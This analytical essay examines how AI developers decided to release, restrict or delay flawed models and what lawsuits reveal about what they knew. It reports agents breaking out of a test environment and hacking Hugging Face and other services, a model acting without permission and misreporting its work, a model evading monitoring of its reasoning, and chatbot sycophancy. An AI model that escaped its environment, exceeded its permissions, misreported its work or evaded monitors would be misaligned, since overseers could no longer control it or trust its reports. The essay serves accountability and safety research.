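On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before. Within days, users were posting insults and threats they had received from Bing. In a long conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, explaining that very long ones could confuse the model. The company began to loosen the limit four days later.

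Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and other countries in 2022, and that November a user complained on a Microsoft support forum that it was rude. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned Microsoft against rushing and said the model needed more training. The people who decided to launch the chatbot may not have seen the forum post, but they were more likely to have known about a warning from the supplier.

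How much Microsoft used RLHF is still unclear. It confirmed in March 2023 that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4 but never fully described the training. The writer Gwern Branwen argued at the time that the chatbot behaved like a model tuned on dialogue without RLHF. If he was right, Microsoft had left out human feedback that could have helped correct the chatbot's behavior. Either way, training for raters' approval probably didn't cause the insults, because raters are unlikely to have rewarded them.

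### Meta's rules for its companions

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. The rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and, after Reuters asked about the passages on such conversations, removed them and called them erroneous.

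The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors, and that staff had raised concerns. Two people told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026.

Meta had listed romantic replies to children as permitted behaviour in a written document, so nobody needed a test to discover this fault. Staff and contractors used the document when building and training the chatbots, and a rater who follows its rules has no reason to mark down such a reply. Human feedback could therefore spread the fault but didn't originate it. Meta was also optimising these chatbot characters for engagement in the tests that Nie and colleagues describe.

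### Two failures of Grok

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler on the social network X. The company deleted posts and stopped Grok's text replies there. It later blamed a change to the model's instructions that had been live for 16 hours. The instructions included directions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, to be engaging and not to fear offending people. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July.

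If xAI's account is right, human feedback played no part, although Grok's instructions explicitly called for something close to what training on approval rewards. xAI already knew that changing the instructions could cause problems. In May, an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had promised stricter reviews.

The second failure did far more harm. Around the end of 2025, X made it easy to edit photographs with Grok, and users asked it to undress women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On 9 January 2026, xAI restricted the tool on X to paying users. Five days later, after Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and the British regulator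 Ofcom opened an investigation, X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

Journalists had shown in August 2025 that Grok's video tool would make sexual clips of a celebrity. A source told CNN that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, had objected to restrictions on the image tool. xAI chose which requests the tool would refuse, so ratings don't explain this fault either. The company could have checked whether the tool refused them by typing in a few.

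### Mythos Preview and Muse

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview instead of releasing it generally, because its own tests had found the model unusually good at discovering and exploiting security flaws. Those organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The danger was that attackers could use the same abilities. Human feedback had not caused this danger and could only partly contain it, by training the model to refuse.

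Meta's delay is much less well documented. In September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that the company had postponed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) identifies Muse as Meta's personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user. Zuckerberg did not say what fault had caused the delay, so it is unclear whether human feedback was involved.

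According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Zuckerberg argued that companies have reason to delay because developers face serious legal and financial consequences if their models do harm, and because users will reject models that don't act as they intend. In the terms of the release model, he was claiming that λ, the developer's share of the harm, is already high. That is plausible for an agent that might send the wrong email or spend its user's money. It is less convincing for companion chatbots, since Meta had the same legal exposure when it approved the rules of 2025.

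### Training pauses after the attack on Hugging Face

The pauses at OpenAI affected training rather than release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of a test environment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services. They were trying to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but an internal research model mainly drove the intrusion.

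Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour. During one run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. The training was reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not traced the problem to people's ratings. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

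OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems and expanded monitoring. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it continued work on customer-facing products because retrospective tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. Without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests modelled on the incident, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

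A second pause followed on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then suspended training of its most capable models for 11 days.

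During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

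The company said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays", but gave no figure. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the pauses will mean much. If OpenAI could do most of the training that separates GPT-6.1 from GPT-6 in a week, as the post supposes, it could quickly make up for a short pause. That is a fair objection to pausing as a way to slow progress, but the second pause did achieve something specific in repairing the research systems.

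### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest counterpart to the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because OpenAI planned to release it but held it back after its own staff found a fault. The model had been due in ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in October 2026. In internal tests, it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it was more deceptive than its predecessor.

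Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off. OpenAI had reduced the model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks, which it calls laziness. A more persistent model finishes more work, but it may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Customers want the persistence without this side effect, much as they want a chatbot to be kind without being dishonest. It is unknown whether human ratings contributed, and a reward for completing tasks could produce the same result without them.

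OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite competition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day the news came out. But OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, a Senate hearing on rogue agents was days away, and OpenAI's president was expected at the White House the next day.

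OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers still had a model to use without the improvements in the newer one. GPT-6 Astra had faults too. Britain's AI Security Institute found that in simulations it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others will install.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only 50 days after the news about GPT-6.1 and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had criticized GPT-6.1 partly for how it reported its work to users, yet GPT-6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Passages of its system card quoted by thezvi show that it was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning in some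 tests. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI gave no measurement comparing the two and no threshold for release, so outsiders can't tell how much the model improved or whether OpenAI changed its standard.

### Anthropic's delay in November

After OpenAI's delays, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had postponed the first training pass of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from his essay that gives the main reasons as better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend. The delay was not prompted by an incident.

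Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it had in twelve weeks the year before.

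The company had gone public 11 days before, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news may have moved the price, and one day of trading in a new stock is weak evidence, but investors did not visibly react badly to the delay.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that a week earlier, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had told Axios that some unreleased models were harder to control and might never reach the public. Neither company had announced a halt to all releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the risk, as the attack on Hugging Face had already shown.

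These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic view of competition. In October, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that a coordinated slowdown fails if one party doesn't comply, and that Meta wouldn't. That may be true of an industry-wide agreement, but Anthropic delayed its next model after Meta had caught up, without waiting for Meta to do the same.

### What separates the cases

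| Case | Known beforehand | Competition | Decision | What changed it | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | OpenAI's reported warning; a user complaint | Google had just announced Bard | Released | Press and users; 10 days | Extent unknown; possibly a missing remedy |
| Meta's companions, 2025 | Written rules; staff concerns | Pressure from the top for livelier companions | Kept in service | Press; months | Could spread the fault, not its origin |
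| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Similar failure in May | Grok 4 launched the next day | New instructions went live | Public posts; 16 hours | Irrelevant on xAI's account |
| Grok's images, January 2026 | Press reports from August | No clear role | Released | Regulators and public anger; about two weeks | Irrelevant |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic's tests | Rivals a few months apart | Restricted | Not reversed for this model | Not a cause; refusal training a partial remedy |
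| Muse, 2026 | Undisclosed | Meta catching up with the leaders | Delayed for months | Further safety work | Unknown |
| OpenAI's training, August and September 2026 | Early signals, then two incidents | Astra in development | Paused for two weeks, then 11 days | New security measures | No link established |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's tests | Sonnet 5.5 out the same day | Shelved | Successor after 50 days | Unknown |
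| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No incident | GPT-6.2 Astra already out | Training delayed at least six weeks | Due to restart in January | Not a stated reason |

Severity partly explains why some models were held back and others were released. Most of the models held back could break into computer systems or act without permission, and safety frameworks concentrate on dangers of that kind. But generating sexual images of children is also a severe harm, and xAI still released the tool that made them. Companies seem more likely to delay a release over a fault they have already classed as potentially catastrophic.

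Measurement helps when staff disagree. Testers can count how often an agent exceeds its permissions, whereas OpenAI's staff had only their impressions of the GPT-4o update. But a test helps only if the company is willing to act on the result. The faults in Meta's companions and Grok's image tool were easier to find than those of GPT-6.1 Astra, yet both products were released.

Who suffers the harm seems to matter more. An agent that ignores its instructions is a bad product for the businesses that pay for it, and one that attacks another company harms a victim that has lawyers and engineers to respond. Most of the women in Grok's images were not xAI's customers. Teenagers who enjoyed romantic conversations with Meta's characters had little reason to complain, and users flattered by GPT-4o had even less. In these last three cases, the developer could expect to bear a smaller share of the harm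 than it would with a faulty agent.

xAI and Meta faced legal consequences mainly after the harm was done. Legal exposure may have made OpenAI more careful in September 2026, though the company didn't give it as a reason. Delaying a release is easier when the developer has a substitute, and OpenAI had a good one in GPT-6 Astra. A substitute isn't enough by itself to make a developer hold back, since xAI could have left the image-editing feature switched off and kept the rest of Grok running.

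The cases fit the simple release model fairly well: companies waited when the fault threatened their customers or their own security and waiting would do them little harm. This is only a reasonable guess, because there are so few cases and several explanations predict the same outcome in each. OpenAI's pauses also came after two incidents in one summer, and companies are likely to be more careful for a while after an accident.

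The known cases are also an unreliable guide to how often developers release flawed models or hold them back, because the public learns of flawed releases mostly through scandals and of delays mostly through company announcements. Suppose developers release 50 models with known faults and hold back 10. If one in ten flawed releases causes a scandal and companies announce half of their delays, the public hears of five of each, although flawed releases are five times as common. The known cases can also understate how often models are held back, because a developer may drop a bad version during testing and never mention it.

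Companies also choose how to describe a delay. Zuckerberg presented Meta's delay as proof that laboratories can regulate themselves, while Amodei used Anthropic's in an essay calling for regulation. Either delay may have had other reasons too, such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is somewhat better evidence because the Wall Street Journal reported it first and OpenAI named specific faults, but the supporting test results came only from OpenAI.

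## What staff testimony and court filings show

Lawsuits can reveal decisions that neither a scandal nor a company announcement would, because a court can question employees under oath and force a company to hand over documents. But most of a complaint is accusation that nobody has tested yet.

The best evidence is sworn testimony from someone who saw the event, or a document written at the time. Public statements by named people rank next, because the speakers risk their reputations. Anonymous interviews are only as reliable as the reporter's checking. An allegation in a complaint is weak evidence unless stronger evidence supports it.

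### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued it in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk wanted $150 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. A victory could also have helped his own AI company, xAI, by holding back a competitor, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

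Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave the testimony most relevant to releases. According to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she testified that Sam Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. Asked whether Altman had told the truth, she said no.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI describes a similar episode from 2023. When someone asked the general counsel about the supposed legal advice, he replied "ugh … confused where sam got that impression". The complaint cites a New Yorker article for this message and says Altman was speaking to OpenAI's president, so the two accounts may describe different conversations. Neither shows that the model was released without review or had a serious fault.

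Murati also said Altman was sometimes deceptive. She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to criticise him. But she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would fall apart, so it is hard to dismiss her as a longtime opponent.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on preparing society for advanced AI, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's court report, *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). This was probably part of the Indian trials that preceded Bing's chatbot. Campbell said the model had posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed safety processes it could rely on as the technology became more powerful. Her testimony is therefore good evidence that a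 procedure was skipped, but it does little to show that the release was dangerous.

Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Grok's failures make that easy to believe, and it means that Musk's case against OpenAI did not compare it with a more careful developer.

Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reports that Campbell had watched OpenAI turn from research towards commercial products. She worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 had less experience with safety. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI would dissolve her team. She left because she saw no other job there that would let her do the same work.

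Two former directors testified that the board had been poorly informed. According to a report by the legal news service Law360, which the Florida Attorney General quotes, Tasha McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" and said the board had little confidence that it was getting honest information. Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without properly informing it. Both have stakes in the dispute. McCauley sat on the board that dismissed Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

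If they are right, a company can release a model with a known problem because the people who could stop the release never hear about the problem. Making the company pay for more of the harm would then help less, unless it also led managers to pass on bad news.

Altman gave a different account of the company's choices, arguing that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument deserves weight because a developer without money can't train a competitive model. It also implies that investors' expectations add to the pressure against any delay.

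The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Murati, Campbell or McCauley described the company's safety reviews correctly.

These four former insiders had all left OpenAI before it released the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users. They can testify to how the company handled reviews between 2022 and 2024, but none of them saw it decide to release the update, when it gave good user ratings more weight than testers' doubts.

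### Warnings from inside, and who gives them

Jan Leike ran OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had already told the board in an email that OpenAI put product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. The Florida Attorney General quotes the email as it appeared in the New Yorker, so it has not come out as a court exhibit.

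The email is stronger evidence than the resignation post because Leike wrote it while he still ran the team and could hope to change something. But he had a stake in the answer, since OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of its computing power and the New Yorker's sources say it got 1–2%. His ranking also describes the company in general, not any particular model that OpenAI released with a known fault.

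Other former employees made similar complaints. William Saunders, who had been on Leike's team, said OpenAI prioritized "getting out newer, shinier products". In June 2024, former employees warned in an open letter that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight".

People who resign over safety are not a fair sample of the staff. Colleagues who think the company is careful enough usually stay and have no reason to write an open letter. Others may share the worry but keep quiet to protect their jobs. The number of public critics is therefore weak evidence of how many employees agree with them, though readers can still check a critic's specific claims against other evidence.

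Executives who want a slower pace also have commercial interests. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei postponed a training run in November 2026 and called for regulation, the rules he wanted would also have stopped rivals from using the delay to catch up. His argument may still be sincere, because a company that believes competition is forcing it to hurry would ask for the same rules. The request alone can't show which motive is stronger.

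There is less reason to suspect that private documents were written for an audience. At the trial, lawyers had OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, read from his diary. In a 2017 entry he asked, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" The entry is strong evidence that a founder wanted to be rich, but he wrote it five years before ChatGPT existed, so it is very weak evidence about any release. Messages between the Model Behavior team and whoever approved the April 2025 update would be far more useful. Plaintiffs may obtain such records in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant documents.

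### Many lawsuits, few independent sources

In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI to be coordinated in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases in the plaintiffs' original motion, and warns that such a motion is partisan. Five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. More suits have followed, including one over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, 2026) that conversations with ChatGPT had convinced the boy that a character like his was bound to suffer.

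Governments also took legal action in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, and on 12 June a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that they want to know how OpenAI keeps users engaged, how it treats minors and the elderly, and what it knows about sycophancy. Uko stresses in Tom's Hardware that the subpoena is a request for information, not a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI said it would cooperate. Eight more states filed their own suits in October.

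Much of this evidence has the same origin, so less of it is independent than it first appears. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight states share lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages. Florida's account of Altman relies heavily on a single New Yorker article, whose reporters interviewed more than a hundred people.

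Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. One source raises the probability that the claim is true to 75%, and three independent sources raise it to 96%. Three complaints that copy the same article raise it only to 75%, because they count as one source.

The most widely repeated allegation also seems to combine two separate events. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that most of the suits accuse OpenAI of knowingly releasing GPT-4o too early in May 2024, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The staff warnings about sycophancy on record concerned the April 2025 update, not the rushed May 2024 launch. Discovery may yet turn up an earlier warning about sycophancy, which would strengthen these cases considerably.

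In its complaint, Florida claims direct knowledge only of what OpenAI and Altman said in public. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", which means it thinks the facts are true but can't vouch for them. The complaint quotes a member of OpenAI's preparedness team as admitting that the testing of GPT-4o was "squeezed", but leaves out that he considered the week of testing sufficient.

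The state also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time, but cites no source for his involvement. The estate of Suzanne Adams makes the same accusation, according to AP's *Open AI, Microsoft Face Lawsuit over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025). In Kahn and colleagues' account, however, Murati turned the staff down. Altman may have set the date, but nobody has yet published evidence that he heard the staff's objections and dismissed them.

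Florida alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy as a feature "to manipulate users". This is the least convincing part of its case, because training on ratings can produce flattery without anyone asking for it, and OpenAI withdrew the worst version within days. It is much easier to argue that the company knew about the flattery in the versions it kept and accepted it, and proving that would be enough for most of the legal claims.

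### What "knew" means in law

The suits combine several legal theories, each with its own standard of knowledge. State laws differ in detail, but the usual rules are roughly these:

| Theory | What the plaintiff has to show | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, strict liability | An unsafe design caused the harm | None |
| Failure to warn, strict liability | The developer gave no adequate warning of a risk | Experts knew of the risk, or could have known |
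| Negligence | The developer took less care than a reasonable company would | It knew, or should have known |
| Negligence through breaking the law on assisted suicide | The developer deliberately helped or encouraged a suicide | Deliberate conduct |
| Deceptive or unfair trade practices | Misleading claims, or conduct that seriously injures consumers | Often none, though it can increase penalties |

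In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sue OpenAI for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The strict liability claim for defective design doesn't require them to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew of the danger. They still allege that OpenAI knew, partly because a company that consciously disregards a danger can face punitive damages in California.

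Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege a defect that National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls "sycophantic design". Proof that a safer design was available would help them. OpenAI had one by August 2025, in GPT-5, but it is less clear what the alternative was when GPT-4o came out in May 2024.

In a failure-to-warn claim, published research counts even if nobody at OpenAI acted on it. Researchers had described sycophancy in 2022 and found it in assistants from several companies in 2023. A developer would struggle to claim a year later that the risk was unknown. It could still argue that nobody then knew flattery might contribute to psychosis or suicide, which is a much more serious danger than a wrong answer.

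A developer that never tested its model for a problem can still be found negligent, because a court can ask whether a reasonable company would have tested. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, although its own rules barred the model from flattering users and Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. If a problem counts as known only once the developer has observed it or its own staff have warned of it, a company can avoid blame by not testing. Negligence law weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it, because a plaintiff can prove a measured fault more easily than a missing precaution.

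Four of the coordinated cases rest partly on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. That standard is far harder to meet, because a company can know that its model sometimes validates users' despair without intending to help anyone die, and because courts have little experience of attributing a chatbot's words to its maker's intentions.

Bowen Wan's family alleges that GPT-4o drew up a schedule of about 25 days for stopping her epilepsy medicine, and that she died soon after her last dose, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text in OpenAI's Model Spec, but the Spec's guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".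 However, a fixed ban on discussing prescriptions would also stop ChatGPT from explaining a doctor's instructions, a drawback the copyright rule doesn't have. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that Wan had used a model it has since discontinued.

The suits over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, concern what OpenAI knew about the shooter. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company had closed her account in June 2025 because of violent content but did not tell the police. OpenAI maintains that the conversations did not meet its threshold of imminent and credible risk. The shooter later opened a second account, and Altman has since publicly expressed regret that nobody alerted the authorities. Knowing that a user may be dangerous is different from knowing that a model has a fault, and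 OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to call the police even if it had trained the model better.

### Deceiving customers, and OpenAI's replies

The states argue that OpenAI told parents and other customers ChatGPT was safe and reliable when it wasn't. They mostly avoid the question of whether it caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement. The states point to whistleblowers as proof that the company knew of the dangers. They want penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

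OpenAI's own disclosures can help either side. Florida quotes a warning in the company's 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model may give advice on committing crimes, and treats it as proof that OpenAI knew of the problem. The same passage is also evidence that OpenAI wasn't hiding it. Florida says the company's advertisements don't mention that ChatGPT can be wrong, so a court may have to decide whether a sentence in a technical report counts as warning customers who saw only the advertisements.

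Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in the Raine case and blamed the boy's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Misuse may be a reasonable defence where someone has worked hard to get around a safeguard. "Unforeseeable" is harder to defend, because years earlier Gretchen Krueger had tested how OpenAI's technology answered questions about suicide.

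The company also describes ChatGPT as a "software based service". Product liability covers products, not services, so if judges accept the description, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still sue for negligence.

OpenAI told the eight states that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). But a low average can hide heavy use by the people in the lawsuits. For example, if 99 teenagers use ChatGPT for 10 minutes a day and one uses it for five hours, the average is still under 13 minutes.

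### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable for any of these deaths. The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit in Florida against Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. In May 2025 the judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. The company had argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes, but the judge was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", according to the Daily Journal.

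Lawyers disagree about how much that ruling settled. The National Law Review article states that the court treated the chatbot as a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defendants' side, says the question stayed open. The parties settled before the court reached the merits, so no jury decided whether the design was to blame. Kentucky has since sued Character.AI too. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls that suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

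Section 230, a US law, often protects websites from liability for what their users post. It will probably protect chatbot developers less. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that it doesn't apply because OpenAI itself publishes what ChatGPT writes.

The rulings against OpenAI so far are procedural. In April 2026 a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, continue its case alongside the one his mother's estate had brought in state court. The judge reasoned that encouraging a man to harm himself was not necessarily the same question as encouraging him to harm someone else, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The same month, another judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked, according to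 Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026).

Causation will be hard to prove even with good documents. Soelberg had struggled with alcohol for years, and the conversations he posted online don't specifically discuss killing his mother or himself. His mother's estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. Lawyers choose the most disturbing passages for a complaint, so a reader can't tell how often the chatbot urged the same person to get help.

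The threat of liability can influence a developer before any verdict against it. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction among minors and awarded $381 million in total, according to The Next Web (2026). In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. An OpenAI executive deciding on a release now has reason to estimate λ, the company's share of the harm, as higher than in 2024, even though no court has yet made OpenAI pay.

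On 3 December 2026 a judge refused OpenAI's request to keep most of the Tumbler Ridge conversations secret. She allowed it to hide one person's name and instructions for making weapons, and ordered the parties to file the rest publicly by 8 December. Outsiders can then compare at least some of the plaintiffs' allegations with what ChatGPT wrote.

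## How release practice compares with research and with promises

A court deciding whether a developer was negligent may ask when a careful company would have begun testing for a fault. That date can be roughly estimated from published research, which shows when a developer could first have known what to look for. Developers have also set standards for themselves by promising to test for certain faults or to stop if a model became too dangerous.

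### From first warning to release test

In her September 2021 essay *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, warned that training could produce "sycophants", models that do whatever pleases people in the short term. The table traces sycophancy from that warning to OpenAI's release tests. It also covers the weakening of safeguards in long conversations.

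| Step | Sycophancy | Weaker safeguards in long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Early public warning | September 2021: Cotra's essay | February 2023: Microsoft says very long chats can confuse Bing's chatbot |
| Published test | December 2022: Anthropic's evaluation | April 2024: Anthropic shows that very long prompts can wear down a model's refusals |
| OpenAI acknowledges it in ChatGPT | April 2025 | August 2025 |
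| OpenAI promises a release test | May 2025 | No separate promise |
| Results published | August 2025: rates in the GPT-5 card | August 2025: many-turn tests for prohibited content; October 2025: long conversations with people in distress |
| Published score that would stop a release | None | None |

The lag for sycophancy is about two years and eight months, counting from Anthropic's evaluation to the GPT-5 card. Counting from Cotra's essay would make it almost four years, but that is less fair because she was imagining more powerful systems and her essay included no test that developers could run. Anthropic published its evaluation less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI could have used it for nearly as long as ChatGPT has existed. The evaluation mostly tested whether a model repeats a user's political or philosophical views, and might have missed GPT-4o's extravagant praise.

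After users complained about GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI took about 15 weeks to publish sycophancy rates, which it did when it released a new model. It had started work on a test before the complaints, so developing the test and publishing the results took longer than 15 weeks in total. Even so, the speed suggests that the lag was due more to low priority than to technical difficulty.

Microsoft limited conversations with Bing's chatbot to five turns, a crude measure that required no testing. OpenAI allowed long conversations and tried to make its model more reliable in them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

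OpenAI was studying emotional reliance by May 2025 but released GPT-5 that August without a finished test for it. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI explained that such problems are hard to measure because they seem to be rare. It then worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to the model and published test results that October. OpenAI included the tests in the GPT-5.1 system card in November, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI GPT-5.1 System Card Addendum Expands Mental Health and Emotional Reliance Evaluations* (2025).

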